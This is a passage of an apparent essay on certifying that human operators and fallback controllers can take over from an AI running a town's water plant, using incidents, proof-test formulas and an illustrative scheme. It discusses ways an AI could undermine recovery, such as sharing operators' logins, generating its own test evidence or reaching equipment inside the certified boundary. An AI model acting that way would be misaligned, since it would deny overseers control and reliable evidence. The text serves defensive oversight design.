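#### Ukraine's grid operators, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and used them to open circuit breakers. At least 27 substations went offline and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers locked the operators out of their screens, wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried remote commands to the substations. They had also tampered with the backup power supply for offices or computer rooms at one or more of the companies.

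The operators could no longer do anything from the control room. Field crews instead went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand, using controls the attackers could not reach. All service was back within three to six hours, according to SANS, an American cybersecurity training institute. This was possible because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, as Behr and Sobczak (2016) reported in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*.

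SANS warned that utilities which rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. Restoring power in Ukraine also suited manual work because an open breaker is a visible fault with a known remedy, and it needs no further attention once a crew has closed it. Dosing chemicals by hand for two months would be much harder. Even in Ukraine, the companies were still running under constraints when the US government reported on the attack in late February.

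#### Norsk Hydro, 2019

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to run much of its business by hand after ransomware encrypted its files. An operator at one of its plants found the ransom note at 10:45 pm GMT on 18 March 2019. About four hours later, the head of enterprise service management decided to shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

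Production was not directly connected to the office network, so most factories could keep working, at least for a while. But they had lost their customer lists and order books, and staff searched wastepaper baskets for printouts, company managers recall in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Some production lines stopped. The chief financial officer said most plants were working normally by going back to old manual methods, Computer Weekly reported at the time.

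Some machines at Norsk Hydro had been automatic for so long that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand, so retired employees who knew how came back to help. They volunteered, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article for Microsoft, which had helped with the recovery. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, thought newspapers exaggerated when they said pensioners had saved the company. But he admitted that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" in pursuing efficiency, and had learned to put some manual controls back.

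One plant in Belgium was almost unaffected because its sales manager, who didn't trust the IT system, printed out all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder. *The ironies of human factors* argues that this kind of variation in how people work is indispensable, and a company that had made him follow a standard process instead would have lost its best fallback at that site.

Despite this success, the attack cost about $71 million, and full recovery took more than a year. Idaho National Laboratory says manual work lasted about three weeks, while Molland says it lasted six to eight weeks for most of the group. Retired experts also won't be available indefinitely, and a plant that has used AI from its first day will never have any.

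Neither attack involved an AI, and both were hard to miss. An AI that makes a silent error doesn't leave a ransom note.

### Permission to intervene

At Norsk Hydro, someone had the authority to shut down the whole company's computers in the middle of the night. The company had also rehearsed its response to a cyber attack, though a smaller one, and had an emergency organisation at every level. If an operator has to find a senior manager at 3 am before taking control from an AI, the search may use up the time budget.

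Formal authority to take over isn't enough if operators get into trouble for using it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. When an AI saves money every hour it runs, an operator who switches it off over a false alarm causes a visible loss, while one who waits usually faces no consequences.

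Operators who can only switch off the AI for the entire site have a strong reason to wait for more evidence before acting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analysed 695 incidents involving AI agents and found that users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, and that few interfaces offered them. In a plant, such controls might let an operator freeze the AI's targets, take over one pump or return the AI to an advisory role.

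### When taking over makes things worse

Plants often install an AI because it does the job better than people, so a human takeover can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. Air France 447 is an extreme case. In tests of the Air Force's collision avoidance system, even brief overrides by pilots proved dangerous.

The risk is greatest when most alarms are false. Suppose that in the hour after an alarm, a healthy AI causes harm 0.5% of the time, a faulty AI 60% of the time and an operator running the plant by hand 5% of the time. If one alarm in a thousand is real, as in the earlier monitoring example, leaving the AI in control leads to harm after about 0.6% of alarms, while taking over leads to harm after 5%. Taking over is better only if more than about 8% of alarms are real.

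The result depends on how bad the harm is. If a faulty AI does 100 times as much damage as an operator's mistake, taking over is slightly better than leaving the AI in control, even when only one alarm in a thousand is real. In either case, it would be better to check whether the alarm is real before taking over, for example with a ten-minute laboratory test, if the plant can safely wait that long.

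An AI may outperform the operator over a year and still do far worse during an hour when its sensors are wrong, so a good average is no reason to leave it in control when it is failing. Human intervention can also improve results considerably. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three AI agent systems in which a person could step in, and all three did better than fully autonomous ones. However, the tasks were ordinary computer work, where a user can usually stop and think.

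Workload may explain part of the difference. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which people did better with manual control when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. This suggests that a recovery path should give operators time before they have to make decisions.

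### Keeping operators able to take over

The most direct way to give operators time is to let an automatic fallback handle the first minutes. Bainbridge thought an automatic response was essential when a failure develops within seconds, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't make that response reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, a simple controller could hold a waterworks at a cautious dose and a reduced flow for half an hour, which is about how long manual operators take to understand what a plant is doing. The pilots of Air France 447 had no such interval when the autopilot disconnected.

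The fighter aircraft's collision avoidance system has to work for only a few seconds. The case for a half-hour version rests on Bainbridge's reasoning, not on a trial. That version also would not help operators in the weeks after that, when they have to rely on their skills.

To keep those skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Fifteen minutes in an eight-hour shift would take up about 3% of the AI's running time. Operators should do this when the plant has spare margin, such as when the town's tank is full. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that operators should use the time to predict, plan and diagnose, since holding a valve steady exercises the skill least likely to fade.

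The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that manual practice is enough. After they began using AI, the endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more manual work than any plant would schedule, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. If the AI caused the fall, frequent practice did not prevent it. Operators may also need feedback on how well they did, for instance by comparing the dose they chose with the result in the settling basin.

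Simulators let operators practise faults that would be too dangerous to create in the plant. According to Bainbridge, a very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Drivers took over faster the second time, which is some evidence that experience helps. But Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline training handled instrument faults no better than other pilots. They suspect that the training covered only a few familiar failures. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies by training on faults known to the trainer but not to the trainee. Such drills can also test the recovery path.

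Better displays and alerts have the most quantitative evidence. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and associates takeover alerts with a 64.7% shorter takeover time, and displays in the driver's line of sight with a 14.8% shorter one. These figures measure speed and come from cars, where the right response is often just to brake or steer. For plants, Bainbridge favoured showing the main readings on displays wired directly to the instruments, which would still work if the computers failed. She also wondered whether a display could be too good, since operators who never have to think about the information may learn less from it.

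The evidence is weakest on minimum staffing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds no established threshold for how much oversight is enough when one person supervises many agents. A plant can at least calculate how much manual work it would have without the AI. Suppose one operator supervises an AI that runs 12 pumping stations, and each station would need ten minutes of attention an hour without it. That is two hours of work every hour, so the plant would need two people at all times, even with no travel or breaks. Filling two posts around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for holidays, illness or training.

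Few managers will want to pay nine people to stand by for an AI that rarely fails. Cross-trained staff from other departments or neighbouring utilities could fill some of the posts, if they practise on this plant's equipment and their own employer doesn't need them on the same day. Bainbridge foresaw that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

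## Testing that an idle fallback still works

Idle equipment can lose its ability to take over, just as operators lose some of their skill when an AI does the work. If a standby pump seizes, nobody notices until the plant needs it, whereas somebody notices within minutes if a pump in daily use seizes. The standby pump's fault is a *hidden failure*, and a *proof test* is a periodic test meant to reveal such failures before an emergency. The Navy's periodic inspections of certified submarines serve the same purpose.

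HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that people notice some faults because they make safety equipment act when it shouldn't, as when a valve closes for no reason. Self-checking can catch others. The remaining dangerous faults stay hidden, and the equipment is more likely to have one the longer it goes without a test.

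An AI system's idle fallback can stop working without any physical damage. The operators' emergency login may have expired, a firewall update may block the fallback controller, or the night shift's printed instructions may include turning a valve that contractors removed last year.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Industrial safety standards estimate the risk with a simple formula:

> average chance that the fallback fails when needed ≈ λ × T / 2

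Here λ (lambda) is the number of hidden failures per year, and T is the time between tests in years. The result is known in the standards as the *average probability of failure on demand*. The formula divides by two because a fault can occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose a fallback has one hidden failure every ten years, so λ is 0.1. The chance that it fails when needed is about 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this figure is also the share of time the equipment is out of action. With yearly tests, the fallback is therefore broken for an average of 18 days a year while everyone believes it works. Monthly tests reduce that to a day and a half.

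The formula holds only if the plant seldom needs the fallback. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits demands to one a year and to twice the number of tests. Above those limits, a real emergency will often expose the fault before a test does. The formula also assumes that repairs are quick and its result is small.

A fallback that takes over from the AI every week is outside these limits. Almost every hidden failure will cause a failed takeover within days, so monthly tests hardly help. The plant needs a fallback that breaks less often, or one that checks itself continuously.

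### What a test leaves out

The formula also assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, explain that this means the test conditions match those of a real emergency, the test finds every hidden fault and causes no new ones, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, argue that assuming tests find every fault is far too optimistic for many plants, because deliberately upsetting a process to test its protection is often impractical or even dangerous.

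The share of hidden failures that a test can find is its *coverage*, which engineers often misunderstand or overlook, according to Automation.com's *Safety*. If the coverage is C, and the other failures wait L years for a complete overhaul, then:

> average chance of failure ≈ C × λ × T / 2 + (1 − C) × λ × L / 2

Suppose the yearly test in the example can find only 70% of failures, and the rest wait ten years. The failures it can find contribute 3.5% and the others 15%, for a total of 18.5%. (The formula overstates figures this large a little, and an exact calculation gives about 17%.)

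| Regular test | Coverage | Wait for the other failures | Chance that the fallback fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100% | None | 5% |
| Monthly | 100% | None | 0.4% |
| Yearly | 70% | 10 years | 18.5% |
| Monthly | 70% | 10 years | 15.3% |
| Yearly | 90% | 10 years | 9.5% |
| Yearly | 70% | 2 years | 6.5% |

Running the 70% test twelve times as often lowers the 18.5% by only about three percentage points, while adding one complete test every two years lowers it by twelve points. A test's coverage can therefore matter more than its frequency.

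Control Global's *SIS* shows that failures missed by the regular test account for most of the risk once they go undetected for longer than C/(1 − C) times the test interval, where C is the test's coverage. With yearly tests, that threshold is two years and four months at 70% coverage and nine years at 90%.

HSE gives the example of a shutdown valve in a plant that stops only every four years, with made-up but plausible failure rates. With a full test at each stop, the valve has a 3.2% chance of failing when needed. If staff also move the valve part of the way every three months, the figure drops to 1.5%. But even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 1.4%, because they can't show whether the valve closes completely.

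Rausand and Lundteigen point out that plants use partial tests for two reasons. Some add them to the full tests, which makes the plant safer. Others use them to postpone full tests and save money, which leaves the calculated risk unchanged. If a plant that postpones full tests has overestimated the share of failures that its partial tests detect, it is less safe than before.

In an example from Valve Magazine (2017), assuming perfect tests overstated the risk reduction by a factor of 8.5. The realistic version used test coverage of 90% for the sensor and 70% for the part that acts on the process. It also assumed imperfect maintenance, so test coverage doesn't account for the whole difference.

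A common test of an AI's fallback might be to start the backup controller on a quiet afternoon and check that it responds. That would reveal dead hardware or a wrong password, but not that the controller can't handle a storm or that the operators' screens get their data from the AI's own server.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fallback has taken over successfully n times without a failure. If it fails on a fraction p of transfers, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and unless n is small, it is close to:

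> 3 / n

Thirty successful tests in a row show only that the fallback's failure rate is below about 10%. A fallback that fails one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of passing all 30. To show that the rate is below 1%, a plant needs about 300 successes in a row, which takes 25 years of monthly tests. If one transfer fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests.

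The rule also holds only if the tests resemble the emergency. Thirty transfers on weekday mornings, with the plant's best engineer in the room, don't give an upper bound on the failure rate at 3 am on a Sunday.

### Generators that passed their tests

Emergency diesel generators have some of the best records of any standby equipment. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, counted failures of the main emergency generators at US nuclear power plants from 1998 to 2022:

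| What the generator has to do | Failures | Opportunities | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 282 | 105,430 starts | 0.27% |
| Take the load and run for the first hour | 303 | 91,980 attempts | 0.33% |
| Keep running after that | 263 | 252,074 hours | One per 958 hours |

At these rates, a generator that has to run for 24 hours fails about 3% of the time. Fewer than a tenth of those failures occur at startup, and about four-fifths happen after the first hour. A test that ends once the engine is running would miss most of them.

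More than 95% of the demands on these generators are tests, so Ma checked whether the results also hold in real emergencies. From 2003 to 2022, the generators had to start 597 times because a plant had lost normal power to its equipment, and they started every time. By the 3/n rule, this shows a rate of failure to start below about 0.5%. It doesn't show that the generators start more reliably in emergencies than in tests, since Ma expected only 1.3 failures and put the chance of seeing none at 25%. In the same emergencies, four generators failed after the first hour, compared with the six or so Ma expected.

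Nuclear plants also have more than one generator. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, estimated the chance that the whole emergency power system would fail at 93 US reactors. The average was about 0.06% at the start and 0.18% over 24 hours, in a model that leaves out human error.

Maintenance makes a large difference. Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, compared 239 well-maintained generators with 147 poorly maintained ones in Hong Kong. The first group failed to start 0.13% of the time and ran for an average of 1,662 hours before failing. The second group failed to start 1.65% of the time and ran for an average of only 61 hours. Their formula gives these chances of lasting through a power cut:

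| Length of power cut | Well maintained | Poorly maintained |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 99% | 81% |
| 3 days | 96% | 30% |
| 2 weeks | 82% | Less than 1% |

Marqusee and colleagues had to estimate the number of starts for most of the well-maintained generators, and they describe the Hong Kong group as only one example of poor maintenance. But short tests could easily miss even a difference as big as the one between these two groups. At the Hong Kong rates, a generator that runs for half an hour each month would have about a three in four chance of passing all 12 tests in a year, but less than a one in three chance of lasting through a three-day power cut.

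#### Hospitals

American hospitals use a similar test. *Emergency Generator Monthly Test*, a page from the Joint Commission, which accredits many of them, calls for a cold start and 30 minutes under load. The load must reach 30% of the generator's rating or bring the exhaust to the temperature the manufacturer recommends. A hospital can therefore pass every month without finding out whether its generator can carry the full load.

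During the August 2003 blackout, New York lost power shortly after 4 pm. A generator at the Bayley Seton hospital failed at 7 pm, and the city had to move 31 psychiatric patients by bus, according to Relias Media's *Blackout shows need for generator maintenance*. A generator that fails after nearly three hours can still pass a half-hour test every month. An official report quoted in ProPublica's *Why Do Hospital Generators Keep Failing?* (2012) found that generators at some hospitals had overheated or had switch problems despite passing the required tests. Fuel also ran dangerously low at a few hospitals, partly because delivery trucks had trouble getting through.

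In response to this and other disasters, the Joint Commission added a four-hour test every three years, starting in 2007, according to Relias Media's *JCAHO warns about risk of generator failure*. A fault that appears only after the first half-hour can still go unnoticed for three years. Four hours is also too short to show whether new fuel will arrive.

Hurricane Sandy exposed another gap in October 2012, when NYU Langone Medical Center in New York lost power and both of its backup systems failed. The hospital had to evacuate all 215 patients, and staff pumped oxygen by hand for the most critically ill. A spokeswoman said the generators met every regulation and that the hospital tested them "all the time", according to ProPublica. But part of the system was in a basement that took on eight feet of water. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Emergency backup generators don't always work when needed,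 probe finds* reports that nearly 1,000 people had to leave in the dark, counting the patients at nearby Bellevue Hospital, whose backup power also failed.

Someone reading the building plans could have seen what a flood would do to that basement, but no test on a dry day could have shown it, however long the test ran. A trustee said the hospital's board already knew that the generators were outdated and at risk.

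### Restarting a grid and restoring a backup

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. After a total blackout, operators depend on a few *black start* generators, which can start without it and then feed power to other stations. North American rules require each one to be tested at least every three years. At that minimum rate, a single generator would take 90 years to pass 30 tests.

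The test also covers only part of a restart. The generator starts without outside power and energises a short, dead section of the grid, but nobody can rehearse restarting a whole grid without blacking it out first. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the grid came within minutes of collapse, and most of its 13 main black start generators had outages or other trouble at some point. The cold and the natural gas shortage that endangered the grid also threatened the generators needed to restart it, and a routine test in mild weather would not reveal that risk.

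Data backups can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted the company's main database. GitLab had several ways of recovering the data, but none was working as intended. The regular backup program had been failing because it was an older version than the database it was supposed to copy, and the mail system had rejected its warning emails. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier for other work.

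GitLab had scheduled backups and an alarm in case they failed, but the backups weren't working. Trying to restore the database from backup would have revealed this within a day. The operator of an AI-controlled plant could have the same problem after years of saving the plant's settings every night but never loading them into the fallback controller.

### Which tests reveal most

The common kinds of test form a rough ranking, with the most revealing at the bottom. For a waterworks, they might look like this:

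| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Missing steps, old phone numbers, a generator below flood level | Whether anything works |
| Tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a failure | Confusion about who decides, two plans that rely on the same crew | Whether the equipment works and staff can use it |
| Test of one component | A flat battery, a seized pump, an expired login | Whether the parts work together |
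| Drill on a simulator | Slow or mistaken diagnosis by operators | Any way in which the real plant differs from the simulator |
| Partial transfer, in which the fallback runs one pump | Broken data links, wrong starting values | Whether there are enough people and power for the whole plant |
| Announced full transfer under load | Too little capacity, hidden dependence on the AI | Whether anyone would notice a failure and react in time |
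| Unannounced full transfer under load | Slow detection, slow decisions, an absent manager | Failures and conditions that nobody included in the test |

Most tests skip the first steps of recovery. Everyone knows in advance that the AI will hand over control, so nobody has to detect a failure or decide whether to act. An announced transfer also shows only that a healthy AI gives up control when asked, not that the pumps would ignore a compromised AI that kept sending commands. Engineers can test whether the pumps ignore such commands with a small program that uses the AI's login and keeps sending harmless ones after the switch.

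Detection needs its own test because a silent error sets off no obvious alarm. A tester could set the AI's coagulant dose slightly too low, while keeping the water safe, and time how long the monitor or the operators take to detect the error. If detection takes three hours and the plant's time budget is two, improving the fallback controller cannot make recovery fast enough.

An unannounced test should surprise the staff on shift, but a supervisor who can stop it has to know about it beforehand. Even a good result applies only to what was tested. A few months before Hurricane Sandy, the research organisation RAND ran a no-notice disaster drill at a New York hospital, which did very well, according to ProPublica, but the drill did not test the generators at NYU Langone, another hospital in the city.

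Large exercises can also leave out the failure that eventually happens. Before its 2021 outage, Facebook had regularly taken whole data centres offline to practise recovery. Its engineers said this experience helped them bring services back without a second collapse. But they had never rehearsed losing the network that connects all the data centres, which is what failed.

The simpler tests are still necessary, even though a full transfer ranks above them. A document review takes an afternoon and can find a flood risk that a full transfer in good weather would miss. Operators also learn more from a full transfer if they have already fixed every problem the simpler tests could find.

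The length of a test also matters. A one-hour transfer can show that two operators can run the plant by hand, but only a test that runs through several shifts can show whether there are enough operators and whether they still make good decisions on the third night.

### When a change cancels an old result

A diesel generator that passed its test last month is probably much the same machine today. An AI-run plant may not be the same plant. Suppose the supplier installs a new version of the model and, to save energy, it keeps less water in the tank. The fallback hasn't changed, but it now has to take over from a state in which nobody has tested it. The date of the next yearly test is irrelevant to this risk, so certain events should trigger a test as well:

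| Event | What may have changed | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the AI | Its typical errors and the conditions it leaves behind | The monitor, then a transfer from the new AI's usual conditions |
| New permissions or tools for the AI | Its routes to the equipment | Removing the AI's control |
| New pump, pipe or water source | How the process responds | The fallback controller's settings, on the real plant |
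| Software or network update | Logins and data links | A login and one command through the fallback |
| Departure of an experienced operator | Who can run the plant by hand | A manual drill with the people who remain |

Such changes can cause more failures than ordinary wear. Suppose the fallback in the first example still has one hidden failure every ten years from wear, but the plant also makes four changes a year, each with a 5% chance of breaking the fallback. The changes add 0.2 failures a year, tripling the total to 0.3. With yearly tests, the chance that the fallback fails when needed rises from 5% to 15%. If the plant runs a complete test right after each change, the chance falls to about 1%, because these tests also find faults from wear sooner.

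Changes also reduce the number of tests that count toward the 3/n rule. If a plant tests its fallback monthly and the AI changes every three months, each version gets only three tests. Three successes show only that the failure rate is below about 63%. (The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few tests.) Earlier successes still count for anything the update couldn't have affected, such as a handwheel or a diesel generator. An independent fallback therefore has another advantage, because its test results stay valid when the AI changes. If the fallback shares a server, data and logins with the AI, earlier results may no longer hold after each update.

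A complete transfer after every small update would be impractical for a plant whose AI changes weekly. Engineers can instead run the fallback controller each night on the day's sensor readings, without letting it control any equipment, and look for commands that make no sense. This check takes little effort and can catch a broken data link within a day. It can't replace a real transfer, so the plant might save up minor updates and run one transfer for the batch.

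None of this works if the operator doesn't know that something has changed. A supplier that hosts the AI on its own servers could replace the model overnight. The operator needs either a contractual right to advance notice of updates or a version that stays fixed until the operator has tested the next one.

### When the test causes the accident

The worst nuclear accident in history happened during a test of a fallback. If the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine lost its outside electricity, its diesel generators would need up to a minute to take over the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, as it slowed down, could power the pumps in the meantime. Earlier tests had failed to show that it could, and the engineers planned another for 25 April 1986.

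The grid's dispatcher asked the station to keep supplying power that afternoon, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. During the preparations, the reactor's power fell almost to zero. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, but could reach only 200 megawatts of heat, well short of the plan's minimum of 700. They had also switched off some automatic protections. They started the test anyway, at 1:23 am on 26 April. Less than a minute later, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded. About 30 people died within months, and fallout spread across much of Europe.

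Later investigators put much of the blame on the reactor's design. It was unstable at low power, and the shutdown rods briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. Few plants have a flaw that bad, but any plant that tests its fallback on the live process could repeat the two mistakes made in this test. The planners treated it mainly as an electrical matter and didn't properly review what it might do to the reactor, and the crew continued after conditions went outside the planned range.

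A fallback is also often unavailable while people test or work on it. In Ma's data, the nuclear plants' main emergency generators were out of service for testing, maintenance or repair about 1.4% of the time while the reactors were running. That is about five times the rate at which they failed to start.

Very frequent tests can therefore defeat their purpose. Suppose each test of the fallback in the first example takes it out of service for eight hours:

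| Time between tests | Broken without anyone knowing | Out of service for the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| One month | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Seven weeks | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| One year | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Weekly tests leave the plant without a fallback almost as often as yearly ones. The best interval here is about seven weeks. Testing somewhat more often may be better in practice, because staff can schedule tests for quiet periods, whereas a hidden fault may be present when the plant most needs the fallback.

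Testing in stages reduces the danger to the process. Engineers first run the fallback on a simulator, then let it control one pump while the AI runs the others, then let it run the whole plant for an hour in easy conditions. Longer runs, night shifts and unannounced tests come later, and each stage begins only after the previous one has succeeded. The automatic protections stay on throughout. If a delay pushes the test into a different shift, as happened at Chernobyl, the supervisor postpones it until that shift has prepared.

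A planned test also has an advantage over an emergency, because the AI still works and can take back control. The town in the earlier example could start a test with a full tank of 600 cubic metres and decide in advance to stop at 450, well above the 400 it needs for a recovery. If the fallback pumps 80 cubic metres an hour while the town draws 100, the tank will take seven and a half hours to fall to that level. A two-hour test would end with 560 cubic metres and look like a success, unless someone compared the two flows.

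## Applying the Navy's method to an AI deployment

On 6 January 2025, a winter storm cut the power to the water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia. The plant had a second power feed, backup generators and battery-powered valve controls, but none of them helped in time. According to the Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), the automatic switch to the second feed failed, and the plant had no power for about 80 minutes. Water kept running downhill through the filters into an underground tank, which overflowed into the rooms with the pumps and electrical equipment. The battery system that should have closed the filter valves didn't work, and nobody had put the batteries on the maintenance schedule.

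WTVR (2025), a local television station, reported that no one at the plant when the power failed knew how to start the generators or connect the second feed by hand. The crisis affected about 230,000 residents, according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’* (2025), and the city lifted its boil-water advisory after five days. The engineers who investigated for the state concluded that the city had caused the crisis by failing to test the battery system.

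AI had no part in this, but an AI-run plant could easily depend on the same batteries and night shift. The Navy's rules would have required someone to prove that both worked before the plant went into service.

### An illustrative scheme for one town

Suppose the town from the earlier examples wants an AI to set its pumps and chemical doses. The town draws 100 cubic metres of water an hour, roughly what 12,000 people use. The certification scheme described here is an illustration with invented numbers, and no regulator has adopted it.

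Like SUBSAFE, it has a narrow purpose. It should give maximum reasonable assurance that the town will still have safe water if the AI fails. It does not certify that the AI is accurate or saves money.

#### What goes inside the boundary

The certification boundary contains everything whose failure could let unsafe water out or prevent recovery:

| Inside the boundary | What it does for recovery |
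|---|---|
| Level gauge, turbidity meter and chlorine meter that the AI can't adjust | Reveal a failure without the AI's help |
| Local controller with fixed limits | Blocks dangerous commands to pumps and dosing equipment |
| Lockout switch | Removes the AI's control |
| Outlet valves and their batteries | Keep badly treated water out of the supply |
| Stored water | Gives operators time |
| Manual controls and printed instructions | Let people run the plant |
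| Trained operators on every shift | Do the work the AI was doing |
| Every login that can change any of these | Could disable the fallback in the wrong hands |

Including the operators departs from SUBSAFE, since the Navy tests its crews separately. Richmond is a good reason to include them, because generators cannot serve as a fallback if nobody present can start them.

The AI stays outside what the certificate covers as far as possible. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* recommends a similar shift, from asking whether people can trust an AI to asking whether the damage is limited and recovery is swift when it errs. But leaving the AI out is honest only if the certificate holds whatever the AI does. The engineers therefore have to assume that the AI will send the worst commands its login permits, at the worst moment, and show that the plant can still recover.

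This is fairly easy for the pumps, because the local controller can take them over when the tank gets too low, but it is harder for doses. Suppose the controller accepts coagulant doses between 10 and 40 milligrams per litre, and today's muddy water needs 35. If the AI orders 12, the controller will accept it, because 12 might be the right dose next week. No fixed limit solves this, so the scheme relies on the turbidity meter, which closes the outlet valves if the treated water is too cloudy. This stops the flow of treated water, but the tank can cover the supply for a while.

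In this case, however, the tank has to supply the town for longer than it would after a pump failure. If the staff need half an hour to decide, an hour to reach the plant, and three and a half hours to flush out the bad water and make good water, the town uses 500 cubic metres in the meantime. Adding 50 for gauge errors raises the minimum to 550. The town's tank holds only 600, so the AI would have almost no room to choose when to pump. Suppose the town therefore builds a second tank of the same size.

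#### Six requirements

Each requirement needs a result that a plant can fail, and objective quality evidence that someone else can check:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At 550 cubic metres, the local controller takes the pumps from the AI | Log of a test in which a tester, using the AI's login, ordered the pumps to stop |
| If treated water is too cloudy or has too little chlorine, the outlet valves close within a minute on battery power | Valve timings with the mains switched off, and calibration records for the meters |
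| Any operator can lock out the AI within a minute, and the equipment then rejects all its commands | The equipment's own list of rejected commands |
| Any shift can restore safe water within five hours, without advance warning | Timed notes from an outside observer, and laboratory results |
| The plant meets full demand for 72 hours with the AI's servers and network unplugged | Flow totals, tank levels at the start and end, staff rota, laboratory results |
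| No login available to the AI can change anything inside the boundary | Permission lists from every device, and records of failed attempts |

A plant whose night shift takes five hours and ten minutes fails, even if the day shift takes three hours. The 72-hour run would also expose a fallback that pumps only 80 cubic metres an hour, because the shortfall would reach 1,440 cubic metres, more than both tanks hold.

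The AI must not produce the evidence, and its commands must be distinguishable from a person's. The second condition may be hard to meet. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* cites a 2026 survey in which 68% of respondents could not clearly tell human activity from that of AI agents. If the AI shares an operator's login, no one can tell from the log of a manual drill whether a person or the AI ran the plant.

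Richmond would have failed the battery test and the takeover drill. This is weak support for the scheme, since it is easy, after an accident, to write requirements that would have caught it.

Several of the requirements are already familiar to the water industry. The Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board (2012), a body of public health and environmental officials from American states and Ontario, published criteria for plants that treat river or lake water without staff on site. Operators must be able to run all the equipment manually. The plant must shut down on every major alarm, may not restart by itself, and needs enough stored water to cover the interruption. Approval requires a demonstration period of at least six months, with a certified operator on duty and a challenge test of every critical component. But the board wrote these criteria for conventional automation, and they don't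 cover a controller that is wrong without setting off an alarm, or one that its supplier replaces after the demonstration.

#### When the supplier updates the model

The Navy's re-entry control applies to work inside the boundary. With the AI outside, a new version of the model does not cancel the certificate, because the limits hold for any commands it might send. The town only has to check that the AI is still outside:

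1. The supplier lists what has changed, and the town's engineers compare the new version's logins, data connections and tools with the old one's.
2. If the new version can reach anything more, the engineers open a re-entry. The AI doesn't regain control until the plant has passed every affected requirement again.
3. If it can't, the new version gives advice for two weeks while the old one runs the plant.
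4. A tester repeats the lockout test, and one shift takes over from the conditions in which the new version usually leaves the plant.
5. Someone who did none of this work reviews the records and signs.

An urgent security patch can't wait two weeks. The plant has a certified fallback for 72 hours, so the town could install the patch at once, lock the AI out, and repeat the lockout test within a day or two.

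Any change to the certified parts opens a re-entry, even if it looks minor. Replacing a valve battery or editing a firewall rule may harm the recovery path more than deploying a new model would.

#### Who can refuse, and what the auditor picks

Any of three people could refuse the certificate. The chief engineer is responsible for the requirements, the operations manager presents the evidence, and a certifier from outside the utility, perhaps from the state's drinking water office, decides whether the evidence is good enough. The manager whose budget benefits from the AI's savings can't waive anything. The supplier provides evidence but has no vote. A town of 12,000 may have only one engineer, so it would probably have to share a technical authority with its neighbours.

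An outside certifier won't necessarily flag design problems. In Richmond, neither consultants nor regulators had warned about the plant's design over many years, and the staff took their silence as a sign that the problems weren't urgent.

For the model updates, an auditor could sample what Randall, in *Someone still has to sign it*, lists for audits of software changes: the request for the change, its approval, the test results, and the access settings that prove whoever wrote the change did not also release it. At the waterworks, the auditor would also follow a few items in depth, perhaps one valve battery, from its purchase to its last test, and one night-shift operator, who would have to lock out the AI on the spot. Because falsified records look like good ones, the auditor should repeat some tests instead of only reading the results.

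### What others have proposed

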